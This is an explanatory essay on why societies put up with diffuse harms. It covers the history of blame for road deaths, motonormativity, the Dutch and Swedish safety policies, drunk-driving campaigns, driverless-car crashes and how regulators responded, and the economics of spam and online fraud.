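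Norton argues that the Cincinnati campaign frightened carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs into organising nationally. They had reason to worry, because a slow car offered city people little more than a tram did. They set out to persuade the public that reckless people, rather than speed itself, caused accidents, and that pedestrians could be as reckless as drivers. From 1924, newspaper reporters could send the basic facts of a crash to the carmakers' trade association and receive a finished article for free, which often blamed the pedestrian. Motoring clubs paid for safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the street.

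The word "jaywalker" did much to change public opinion about who streets were for. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too ignorant to behave properly in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining the term to pedestrians, and in one New York safety campaign a slow-moving Model T repeatedly rammed a clown playing a jaywalker. Los Angeles adopted a traffic code in 1925 that confined pedestrians to crosswalks at busy places, and three years later a conference convened by Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, published a similar code for cities to copy. According to Norton, most Americans agreed by about 1930 that streets were mainly for cars.

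Norton documents the industry's campaign thoroughly, but its independent effect is harder to judge. The number of registered cars in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1930, so each year more of the people judging drivers were drivers themselves. Cincinnati's voters also rejected the proposed speed governor before most of the national campaign had begun. Great Britain never made jaywalking a general offence, yet the British also came to live with road deaths, which reached a peacetime high of 7,985 in 1966. The campaign probably hastened a change that mass car ownership would have brought anyway, and shaped the American laws that came with it.

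Blame moved again in the 1960s, towards the manufacturers. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused them of selling cars they knew were dangerous, and General Motors responded by hiring private detectives to investigate him. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal standards for seat belts and other equipment followed. The American death rate fell from more than 5 per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1960s to 1.10 in 2025. Much of the protection was built into the car, and drivers bought insurance for the remaining damage.

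Limiting the speed of every car is still contentious. Since July 2024 the European Union has required all new cars to have a system that warns drivers or slows the car when they exceed the speed limit, but drivers can override it. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required only a warning.

### A different standard for driving

In *Motonormativity* (2023), the psychologist Ian Walker and his colleagues Tapp and Davis tested whether people judge driving more leniently than other activities. They asked 2,157 British adults to rate statements. Each person saw, at random, either a statement about driving or the same statement with a few words changed so that it concerned something else.

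In one pair of statements, 75 percent of respondents agreed that people shouldn't smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the cigarette fumes, but only 17 percent agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes. In another pair, 37 percent agreed that if someone leaves belongings in the street and they are stolen, it is the owner's fault and the police shouldn't be expected to act. Agreement fell to 8 percent when the belongings were a car. Respondents were also about twice as likely to accept serious injury as a natural risk of driving as they were to accept it as a natural risk of work.

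Walker and colleagues call this bias "motonormativity", and they think it affects officials as well as the public. They contrast road travel, where people treat deaths as unavoidable, with air travel, where airlines may ground planes after a crash until they have applied its lessons, and investigators study even near misses.

The experiment shows that people apply different standards, but some of the difference may be reasonable. A ban on smoking in a crowded street makes smokers wait a short time, whereas a ban on driving there would affect deliveries, buses and people who cannot walk far. Some car owners can only park on the street, but hardly anyone needs to leave a suitcase there. The different answers about injury are harder to explain in this way, because work is at least as valuable as driving and employers have a legal duty to make it safe.

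A later survey of American adults repeated the British questions and found a similar double standard. *Why do cars get a free ride?* (2025), by Walker and Marco te Brömmelstroet, tested whether people learn the bias from the places and people around them. Each of the 2,035 people in its international sample judged both motoring and comparable situations.

Academic specialization may have helped make people treat road deaths differently from other violence. Loader (2026) argues in *Beyond motonormative punishment* that criminologists overlook the subject, leaving it to technical specialists and treating road safety as separate from public safety.

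### Refusing to accept the toll

Road crashes killed 3,264 people in the Netherlands in 1971, including more than 400 children. The following year the journalist Vic Langenhoff, whose young daughter had been killed by a car, published an article calling for parents to organise. The article led to a movement called Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder"). Its members held bicycle demonstrations and closed streets so that children could play in them. Like Americans of the early 1920s, they refused to call the deaths accidents.

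The protests were well timed, because the oil crisis of 1973 led the government to ban driving on some Sundays and many people found that they liked the quiet. In 1976 Dutch law recognised the *woonerf*, a residential street where cars must move at walking pace and pedestrians may use the full width. Cities built separate cycle paths over the following decades. In 2024, 675 people died on Dutch roads, 79 percent fewer than in 1971.

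The protests do not explain the whole fall in Dutch road deaths. In 1974 and 1975 the government also introduced lower speed limits outside towns, a legal alcohol limit for drivers and compulsory seat belts. Deaths also fell in most rich countries after the early 1970s as cars and hospitals improved. But the United States had the same improvements, and its road deaths, which peaked at 54,589 in 1972, had fallen by only 28 percent by 2024. Faster population growth in the United States accounts for part of the difference.

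In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. One of its main designers, Claes Tingvall, rejected the idea that society may trade lives against faster travel. Road users must still obey the rules, but Vision Zero also makes the people who design roads and set speed limits responsible for fixing the system when road users make mistakes and die.

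Engineers work out a safe speed from the force that a human body can survive. Where pedestrians and cars mix, that speed is about 30 kilometres an hour. Cars can travel faster where the road keeps them from hitting each other head-on, so Sweden put steel cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, with an overtaking lane that alternates between the two directions. Swedish researchers estimated that this design cut deaths on those roads by roughly three quarters. Sweden's road authority also investigates every fatal crash in depth.

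Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to about 210 in 2024. Sweden badly missed its first target of halving deaths by 2007, when 471 people died. It met a later target of 220 deaths in 2020, with some help from the pandemic. At Sweden's rate per head, about 6,700 Americans would have died on the roads in 2024 instead of 39,254. Americans drive roughly twice as much as Swedes, which explains part of the gap, but a lack of known remedies cannot explain the rest.

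Some economists object to the goal of zero road deaths. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian researcher, argued in 1999 that reaching it could cost so much that it made people poorer and raised deaths from other causes. That is a good argument against spending without limit, but Sweden has not done that. It kept its cars and motorways, and chose barriers partly because they were cheaper than building new roads.

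Setting a goal of zero road deaths is not enough to achieve it. Los Angeles promised in 2015 to end them by 2025, but deaths on its streets rose from 186 that year to more than 300 in 2023. The new UN declaration commits governments to Sweden's approach, under the name "safe system", but they still have to pay for it and slow drivers down.

### Drunk driving

American drivers who killed someone while drunk used to have a fair chance of avoiding prison. On May 3, 1980, a driver with previous convictions for drunk driving killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked along a road in Fair Oaks, California. He had been out on bail for two days after another drunk-driving crash. Police officers told her mother, Candy Lightner, that he would probably spend little time in jail. She founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that year and called deaths caused by drunk drivers the only socially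 acceptable form of homicide.

Olson's account of why victims fail to organise did not fit the members of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), because a bereaved parent has lost enough to campaign for years without expecting any personal gain. Members sat in courtrooms to watch how judges sentenced offenders, showed legislators photographs of their children, and insisted on the word "crash" instead of "accident". Few people would defend drunk drivers, and MADD did not ask its supporters to give up driving, or even drinking.

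State legislatures passed hundreds of new laws in the next few years, including automatic licence suspensions and compulsory jail terms. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. Congress used the same method in 2000 to set a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 percent for drivers, which the last states adopted in 2004. Campaigners also promoted the designated driver, a member of a group who agrees not to drink.

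Deaths fell a great deal. The first two rows below use NHTSA's estimates of deaths in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level over 0.08.

| | 1982 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in drunk-driving crashes | 21,113 | 12,429 | 41 percent lower |
| All other road deaths | 22,832 | 28,596 | 25 percent higher |
| Miles driven | 1.6 trillion | 3.3 trillion | About twice as many |

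The fall in drunk-driving deaths therefore accounts for all of the net fall in American road deaths between those years. If drunk-driving deaths had risen by 25 percent like the others, there would have been about 26,400 in 2023, or 14,000 more than there were. That difference roughly measures the effect of changes specific to drunk driving. It may overstate that effect, since mobile phones and heavier vehicles probably increased the other deaths.

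The best-studied laws account for only part of the change. In a 2001 review, Ruth Shults and colleagues found that lowering the blood alcohol limit to 0.08 typically cut alcohol-related deaths by about 7 percent. Most states lowered their limits after the mid-1990s, when there were about 13,000 such deaths a year, so the lower limit would save about 900 lives a year. NHTSA has credited the drinking age of 21 with saving a similar number. Together, the two laws would account for about a fifth of the fall of 8,700 deaths, and a smaller share of the 14,000.

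Shults and colleagues found that police checkpoints also cut alcohol-related crashes by about 20 percent. Jennifer Dang (2008), in a statistical study for NHTSA, credited the laws with a substantial part of the decline up to 2005, but she found that changes in who was driving also played a large role. The population was getting older and more drivers were women, and older people and women drink and drive less than young men.

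Changed attitudes seem the most likely explanation for much of the remainder, though nobody can measure their effect separately from that of the laws. The timing gives this some support, since most of the fall had happened by the mid-1990s, before most states adopted the 0.08 limit. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross also found that the effect of punishment alone tends to wear off. After Britain introduced roadside breath tests in 1967, casualties on weekend nights dropped sharply, then rose again as drivers learned how unlikely the police were to stop them.

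Deaths in drink-driving crashes in Britain fell by 82 percent, from 1,640 in 1979 to about 300 in 2022, while all road deaths fell by 73 percent. England and Wales kept the same 0.08 percent blood-alcohol limit throughout, so a lower limit cannot explain the fall there.

Blame may also have narrowed the choice of remedies. Joseph Gusfield argued in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) that officials and researchers had made the drunk driver into a moral villain, which drew attention away from other causes, such as bars that people can reach only by car. Deaths did later fall sharply while drunk drivers were being blamed, which partly answers his argument. But it helps explain why the figures in the other row of the table rose. Nobody organised on the same scale against speeding or heavy vehicles, for which many more voters would have had to blame themselves.

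Drunk driving still kills some 12,000 people a year in the United States, though almost everyone condemns it. The deadliest drunk-driving crash in American history killed 27 people, most of them children, on a church bus in Kentucky in 1988. Congress did not tell NHTSA until 2021 to write a rule requiring new cars to detect drunk drivers and stop them from driving, and NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline. Like the speed governor that Cincinnati rejected, the device would go into everyone's car, including the cars of people who never drink.

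### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

Driverless cars cause the same harm as other cars when they crash, but there is no driver to blame. In an early case in March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the human operator behind the wheel had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but decided that Uber was not criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber suspended its tests after the crash and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

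On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driver fled. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the vehicle. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's managers made things worse when they met California regulators the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and the regulators later said the company had not shown them that part. On October 24 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped its cars across the country two days later, and by the end of the year its chief executive had resigned and it had dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it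 admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise had been losing a lot of money before the crash, so the injury to one woman did not by itself close the company. But Cruise had lost a year of business while Waymo, its main rival and a subsidiary of Google's parent company, kept growing.

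A crash in Dallas in August 2026 began in almost the same way as Cruise's. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that a human driver hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. He died in hospital. Both vehicles stopped, and the human driver cooperated with the police. Waymo said it was deeply saddened, and police found that nobody was at fault, according to Axios. Although the Dallas crash was deadlier, Cruise's had much worse consequences for the company. The most likely reasons are that the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, which a human driver would probably have avoided doing, and that Cruise tried to play this down. The comparison is not exact, because Texas also regulated driverless cars more lightly than California.

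### Waymo and the first deaths

In October 2025 an interviewer at a technology conference asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. "I think that society will", she replied, adding that companies had to meet a high standard of safety. She also said that Waymo assumed crashes would happen and planned for them.

By then people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, but other road users had started those crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. According to the NBC reporter Bigad Shaban, it was the first fatal American collision to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. A second driver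 then hit and killed the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Another road user also started the Dallas crash, so none of the three tests Mawakana's prediction about a death that people blame on the robot.

Less serious incidents have produced strong reactions. Soon after Mawakana spoke, a Waymo ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco corner shop. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor proposed letting local voters decide whether driverless cars could operate, although human drivers often kill cats without prompting similar proposals.

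On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimates from a computer model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate may well be right, but the model is Waymo's own and leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations, as Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports.

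Regulators have also acted when nobody was hurt. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It had paused them once before that year over similar incidents, and it had recalled all 3,871 robotaxis that used one version of its driving system, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

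Crashes in American road construction zones kill roughly 900 people a year. Nearly all of these crashes involve human drivers, but no state has responded by closing its freeways to them. Treating Waymos differently is partly justified. Thousands of them run the same software, so a fault in one car is probably a fault in all of them, and this fault persisted after the company said it had made corrections. A regulator can also deal with all of those cars by changing a single permit, while it has no comparable way to correct 240 million licensed drivers.

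California has been adding to these powers. In 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not ticket anyone. Under the state's new rules, police can cite the company, and emergency officials can order its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies that break such an order risk losing their permits, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains.

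Cars with partial automation get different treatment because a human is still supposed to be watching the road. In June 2026 a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NHTSA opened a special investigation, according to The Star's *US auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two other fatal crashes, Teslas with driver assistance on were stopped in live traffic lanes, and that the company redacted the reasons from its reports.

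In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes to participants and asked how much blame the human and the machine each deserved. When both had made an error, participants blamed the human more. That tendency would protect a company like Tesla, but not a company that removes the driver. However, in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 death and awarded about $243 million against it.

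### How safe a driverless car must be

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people is now fairly strong. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes that a human driver would never mention, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall difference ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise or any other company, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

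Deaths are too rare to settle the matter so quickly. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the distance needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it will drive n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

We can be 95 percent confident that a self-driving fleet is at least as safe as human drivers if it drives so many miles without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of doing the same. If the human rate is r deaths per mile, this takes about 3 ÷ r miles. At an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

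By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is nearly that distance. But at least two people had died in crashes that involved its cars. Other road users started both crashes, so the deaths count if one is measuring involvement but not if one is measuring fault. If they are included, Waymo would need to drive many more miles before anyone could be confident about the cars' safety. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) also argues that even if the cars prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. The Dutch and Swedish results support that view, although a city can both build safer streets and allow driverless cars.

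The public may not accept self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some participants judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for human-driven cars, and others did so for self-driving cars. For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve relating the level of risk to the share of people who accepted it, then compared the risks that equal shares accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the participants would call the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about a hundred times lower than the existing risk.

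Being four to five times as safe means 75 to 80 percent less risk, and Waymo's injury record already meets that standard, at least in the cities that IIHS studied. A hundredfold reduction is far out of reach. California's ban suggests that a good average isn't enough for regulators either if the cars keep making a mistake that people find alarming. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people for companies to expand.

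Other studies have looked for the source of these demands. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that Americans also wanted self-driving cars to be very safe, partly because most of them believed they drove better than average. To someone who believes that, a car only slightly safer than the average driver would seem less safe than driving themselves. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Yong Du and Xu described the same crash to different participants and changed only whether a person or a computer had been driving. Participants judged the crash more serious when a computer had been driving, whether or not the self-driving car was at fault.

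All of these were surveys, and people's answers may change once they have used the cars. By late 2026, Waymo's passengers were taking more than half a million rides a week. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared release policies and found that allowing driverless cars when they were only 10 percent safer than people would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, perhaps hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. Their calculation assumes that the public would keep using the cars after the first deaths. If a bad crash turned the public against all driverless cars, a cautious release might save more people in the end.

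## Spam email

Spam kills almost nobody, and a single message takes up a few seconds of its recipient's time at most. The losses are spread across nearly everyone who uses email and are tiny for each person. Spam made up 44.99 percent of the world's email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). The share had been 80 to 90 percent for several years before it seemed to start falling in 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013).

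Very little spam reaches people's inboxes. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. At that rate, someone sent 100 spam messages a day would see about three a month. The true blocking rate may be somewhat lower, because Google can count only the spam it eventually recognises.

### What spam costs and what it earns

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought spammers and the merchants they advertised about $200 million in worldwide revenue. Society lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in, a far higher ratio than the paper found for car theft. The ratio would be higher still if it included costs outside the United States. The revenue figure is less certain. *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012), by an economist who discussed the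 paper at a conference, cited about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67.

The $20 billion cost works out to about $64 a year for each of the 314 million Americans at the time, or $1.20 a week. Part of that was time spent on messages that got past the filters, and part was spending on anti-spam technology, which most users never saw as a separate bill. Olson's argument implies that hardly anyone will campaign over a loss that small.

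Spammers earn so little per message that outsiders long had to guess whether spam was profitable. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found a way to measure this using Storm, a botnet, or network of computers that criminals control through malware without the owners' knowledge. Storm's operators sent orders through intermediate machines to the infected computers that mailed the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became intermediates, and changed the links in some of the spam orders passing through them. Anyone who clicked a changed link reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The researchers counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page.

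Over 26 days, the infected computers tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy advertisements. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The site had 10,522 visits and 28 sales, all but one of them for male-enhancement products. That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages, and the orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

A spammer who hired someone else's botnet would have lost money on this campaign. Hired delivery cost just under $80 per million messages, and spammers typically received about half of each sale as commission. For each million messages, the sums were roughly:

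Sales: $2,731.88 ÷ 347.6 = $7.86

Spammer's half: $3.93

Cost of hired delivery: $80

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were advertising on their own behalf, partly because the pharmacy messages went to the same addresses as the messages that spread Storm. Other people owned the infected computers and paid for the electricity and internet connection, so each extra message cost the operators practically nothing.

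The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5 percent of the Storm botnet. If all of it had advertised continuously, it might have sold $3.5 million of goods a year, and the operators' half would have been $1.75 million. Their main expense was probably the equivalent of two or three good programmers. Ignoring smaller expenses such as web hosting, they could have paid three programmers more than $500,000 each a year without losing money.

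Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their results to other campaigns. Chance could also have made a large difference with only 28 sales, and the true average for a campaign of that size might have been as low as 19 or as high as 40. Paying someone else to send the spam would have been unprofitable at either average.

The low cost of sending email through a botnet also explains why spammers write to everyone instead of choosing recipients. A company that mailed printed advertisements paid at least $250 per thousand, so it had good reason to be selective.

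### What the CAN-SPAM Act attempted

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a United States law, allowed unsolicited advertising by email but prohibited false sender details and misleading subject lines. It required advertisers to give a postal address and let people opt out. It also overrode most stricter state laws, including one that California had just passed against unsolicited email advertising. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers could sue spammers, but ordinary recipients could not.

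Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission to consider a national do-not-email list, like the one for telephone sales. The commission advised against it in 2004 because spammers could have used the list to find working addresses.

The Act gave legitimate companies clear rules, but it did little about people like Storm's operators, who were already committing more serious crimes. A stricter law might not have helped much. The European Union had required advertisers to get consent in advance since 2002, but Europeans still received spam from senders their authorities could not reach. Police did catch a few spammers. In 2017 Spanish officers arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian who ran a large spam botnet, while he was on holiday in Barcelona. An American judge later sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody.

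### The banks that took the money

In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets from its servers. The volume of spam fell by more than half almost overnight, then recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts.

One part of the business was much harder to replace. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced what happened after someone clicked on an advertisement. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and placed more than 100 orders with the sites they found. In one case, a botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a domain name from a Russian registrar and led to a server in Brazil, the payment page was on a server in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. The pills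 arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

Most of these services were cheap. Domain names could cost less than a dollar each, and criminals sold access to a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10. But a seller needed days or weeks to open an account that could accept card payments, and few banks would knowingly take such a customer. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software in the study. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, and although many sellers changed banks, only one bank they used was not already on the researchers' list.

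Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain online card payments to the banks that served sellers who advertised through spam. Investigators could update the list of these banks after a few test purchases, probably faster than a seller could open a new account. American banks already refused some payments to gambling sites. The plan would not have affected spam that made money in other ways, such as by driving up a share price.

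### Complaints from brand owners

The government did not adopt the proposal, but companies whose products were being counterfeited soon tried something similar. In 2010 brand owners, payment companies and the White House's coordinator for intellectual property had negotiated a simpler way to complain. A brand owner could make a test purchase and send the evidence to a card network such as Visa, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face fines.

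In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tried to place 676 orders over two years with 40 sales networks, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller whose account closed could lose all of that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

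The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a seller after one of its accounts went out of use. The percentages are calculated from McCoy and colleagues' counts.

| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
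| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove both kinds of seller away from their banks, but only the software sellers were more likely to stop taking orders. This finding rests on just sixteen accounts, though what the sellers wrote at the time supports it. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about all of these networks and targeted each new account they opened. One network told its advertisers that it was closing until it could find another bank. "The sun is setting on the OEM era", wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. A Latvian bank also failed that November, which added to the sellers' difficulties.

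The online pharmacies held out better. Their trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough. To keep out investigators, some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded copies of identity documents, which also scared off real buyers. One advertiser reported that only about 10 percent of orders went through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, or tried to take payment through Western Union.

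Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand, and sellers exploited this. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products, kept their accounts, and continued to pirate other companies' software. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent.

This is good evidence that determined companies could cut off much of the money behind one kind of spam. It does not show that people received less spam as a result, because McCoy and colleagues measured payments, not messages. The fall in spam in 2012 had other possible causes, including the shutdown of two large botnets, Rustock in 2011 and Grum in 2012.

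### Why the payment choke point stayed in private hands

A software company that loses sales to pirates has a large stake in stopping them, and a test purchase costs it a few tens of dollars. It gains when the pirates lose their bank account, whether or not they used spam. The people who received the spam had no right to complain to the card networks, and each had too little at stake to seek that right. The White House helped arrange the agreements, but did so to protect trademarks and copyright.

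Congress banned gambling payments in 2006 after America's major sports leagues had lobbied for restrictions on online betting. No group with similar influence asked for a law to cut off spammers' banks.

Such a law also faced reasonable objections. Levchenko and colleagues noted that the sales might be legal where the banks were, and that people in the trade thought they were meeting a real need in the West. They expected significant political difficulties, and a later case suggests they were right. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that served businesses the department thought likely to commit fraud. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that lawful businesses were losing their accounts, and the department ended the programme in 2017.

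### How filters reduced the demand for action

The public was once more concerned about spam. In 2003 a quarter of American email users told the Pew Research Center that spam had made them use email less. In 2007 Pew found that people were receiving more spam but were less bothered by it. Better filters probably explain much of the change, although people were also seeing less pornographic spam.

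Filters were already very good by 2008. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send its pharmacy advertisements to test accounts. Gmail let about 1 in 14,600 into the inbox, Yahoo let in about 1 in 58,000, and Hotmail let in none. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about 1 in 760. The researchers warned that one short campaign was not enough to rank the services. They also found many smaller mail systems that seemed to have no effective protection.

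Email providers had their own reasons to pay for filtering, since a customer whose inbox filled with spam could easily switch to a competitor. Rao and Reiley pointed out that spam would have cost society much more without this private spending. But spammers stayed in business, and Kanich and colleagues observed that filters had pushed them to send even more messages, so providers had to keep processing enormous amounts of mail that few people would ever see.

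Congress has not substantially tightened the CAN-SPAM Act since 2003. It might have done more if spam filters had been worse, but nobody can prove that. The largest email providers have written their own stricter rules. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3 percent. The providers do not need to go to court to reject mail from companies that break these rules.

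Since these studies, the main concern has also shifted from campaigns like Storm's pharmacy spam, which needed willing buyers, to phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted business to steal passwords or money. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested 11 filtering products and found that phishing messages were difficult to block. Many resembled ordinary invoices or bank notices and led to websites that could look harmless to an automated scanner. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reported that phishing rose sharply at the end of the third quarter of 2026. Someone who steals a password does not need a bank that accepts card payments, so targeting the choke point that Levchenko and colleagues found would do little to stop these frauds.

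## Fraud and ransomware

Fraudsters use spam to reach some of their victims, but fraud costs far more than spam and sometimes ends in death. Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays the criminals, has probably led to the deaths of hospital patients. Both have continued for years, and governments mostly manage them rather than suppress them.

### How much fraud there is

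Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. Fraud accounted for about 85 percent of those losses, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Cryptocurrency investment scams caused the largest losses of any kind of fraud, at $7.2 billion. In these scams, a stranger contacts the victim by text message or through a dating app and later recommends a fake investment platform. The victim sees invented profits and sends more money. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

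The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, collected 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Its total overlaps with the FBI's, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. Both totals miss most fraud. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites research in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for unreported fraud, the agency estimated that consumers lost up to $195.9 billion in 2024. Its estimates vary widely depending on how often it assumes that people with large losses do not report them. For 2023 they ranged from $23.7 billion to $158.3 billion.

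England and Wales have better figures because a national household survey asks about crimes people may never have reported. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, out of 9.7 million crimes in the survey's headline measure. Fraud had risen by 34 percent since the year to March 2017, while the headline total had fallen by 14 percent.

### Small losses and ruinous ones

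Most fraud victims lose little money. Of the 4.2 million frauds that the survey found in the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss. The victim lost less than £250 in 70 percent of those cases and between £250 and £1,000 in another 19 percent, according to the ONS. Victims recovered all their money in 70 percent of the cases with a loss. In 40 percent of all frauds, victims said the crime had not affected them at all.

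About 30,000 cases, or 1 percent of those with a loss, involved losses of £10,000 or more. A year earlier the share was 3 percent, or around 75,000 cases, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). Few people in a survey of the general public have losses that large, so chance may explain much of the difference.

American losses are similarly uneven. About four in five people who reported an impostor scam in 2025 lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, but some lost more than $1 million (Quartz, 2026). The FTC attributes the recent growth in reported losses largely to people who lost $100,000 or more.

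Fraud losses are spread across many people, which explains why most victims do nothing, but not why people who have lost their savings rarely campaign as the members of Mothers Against Drunk Driving did.

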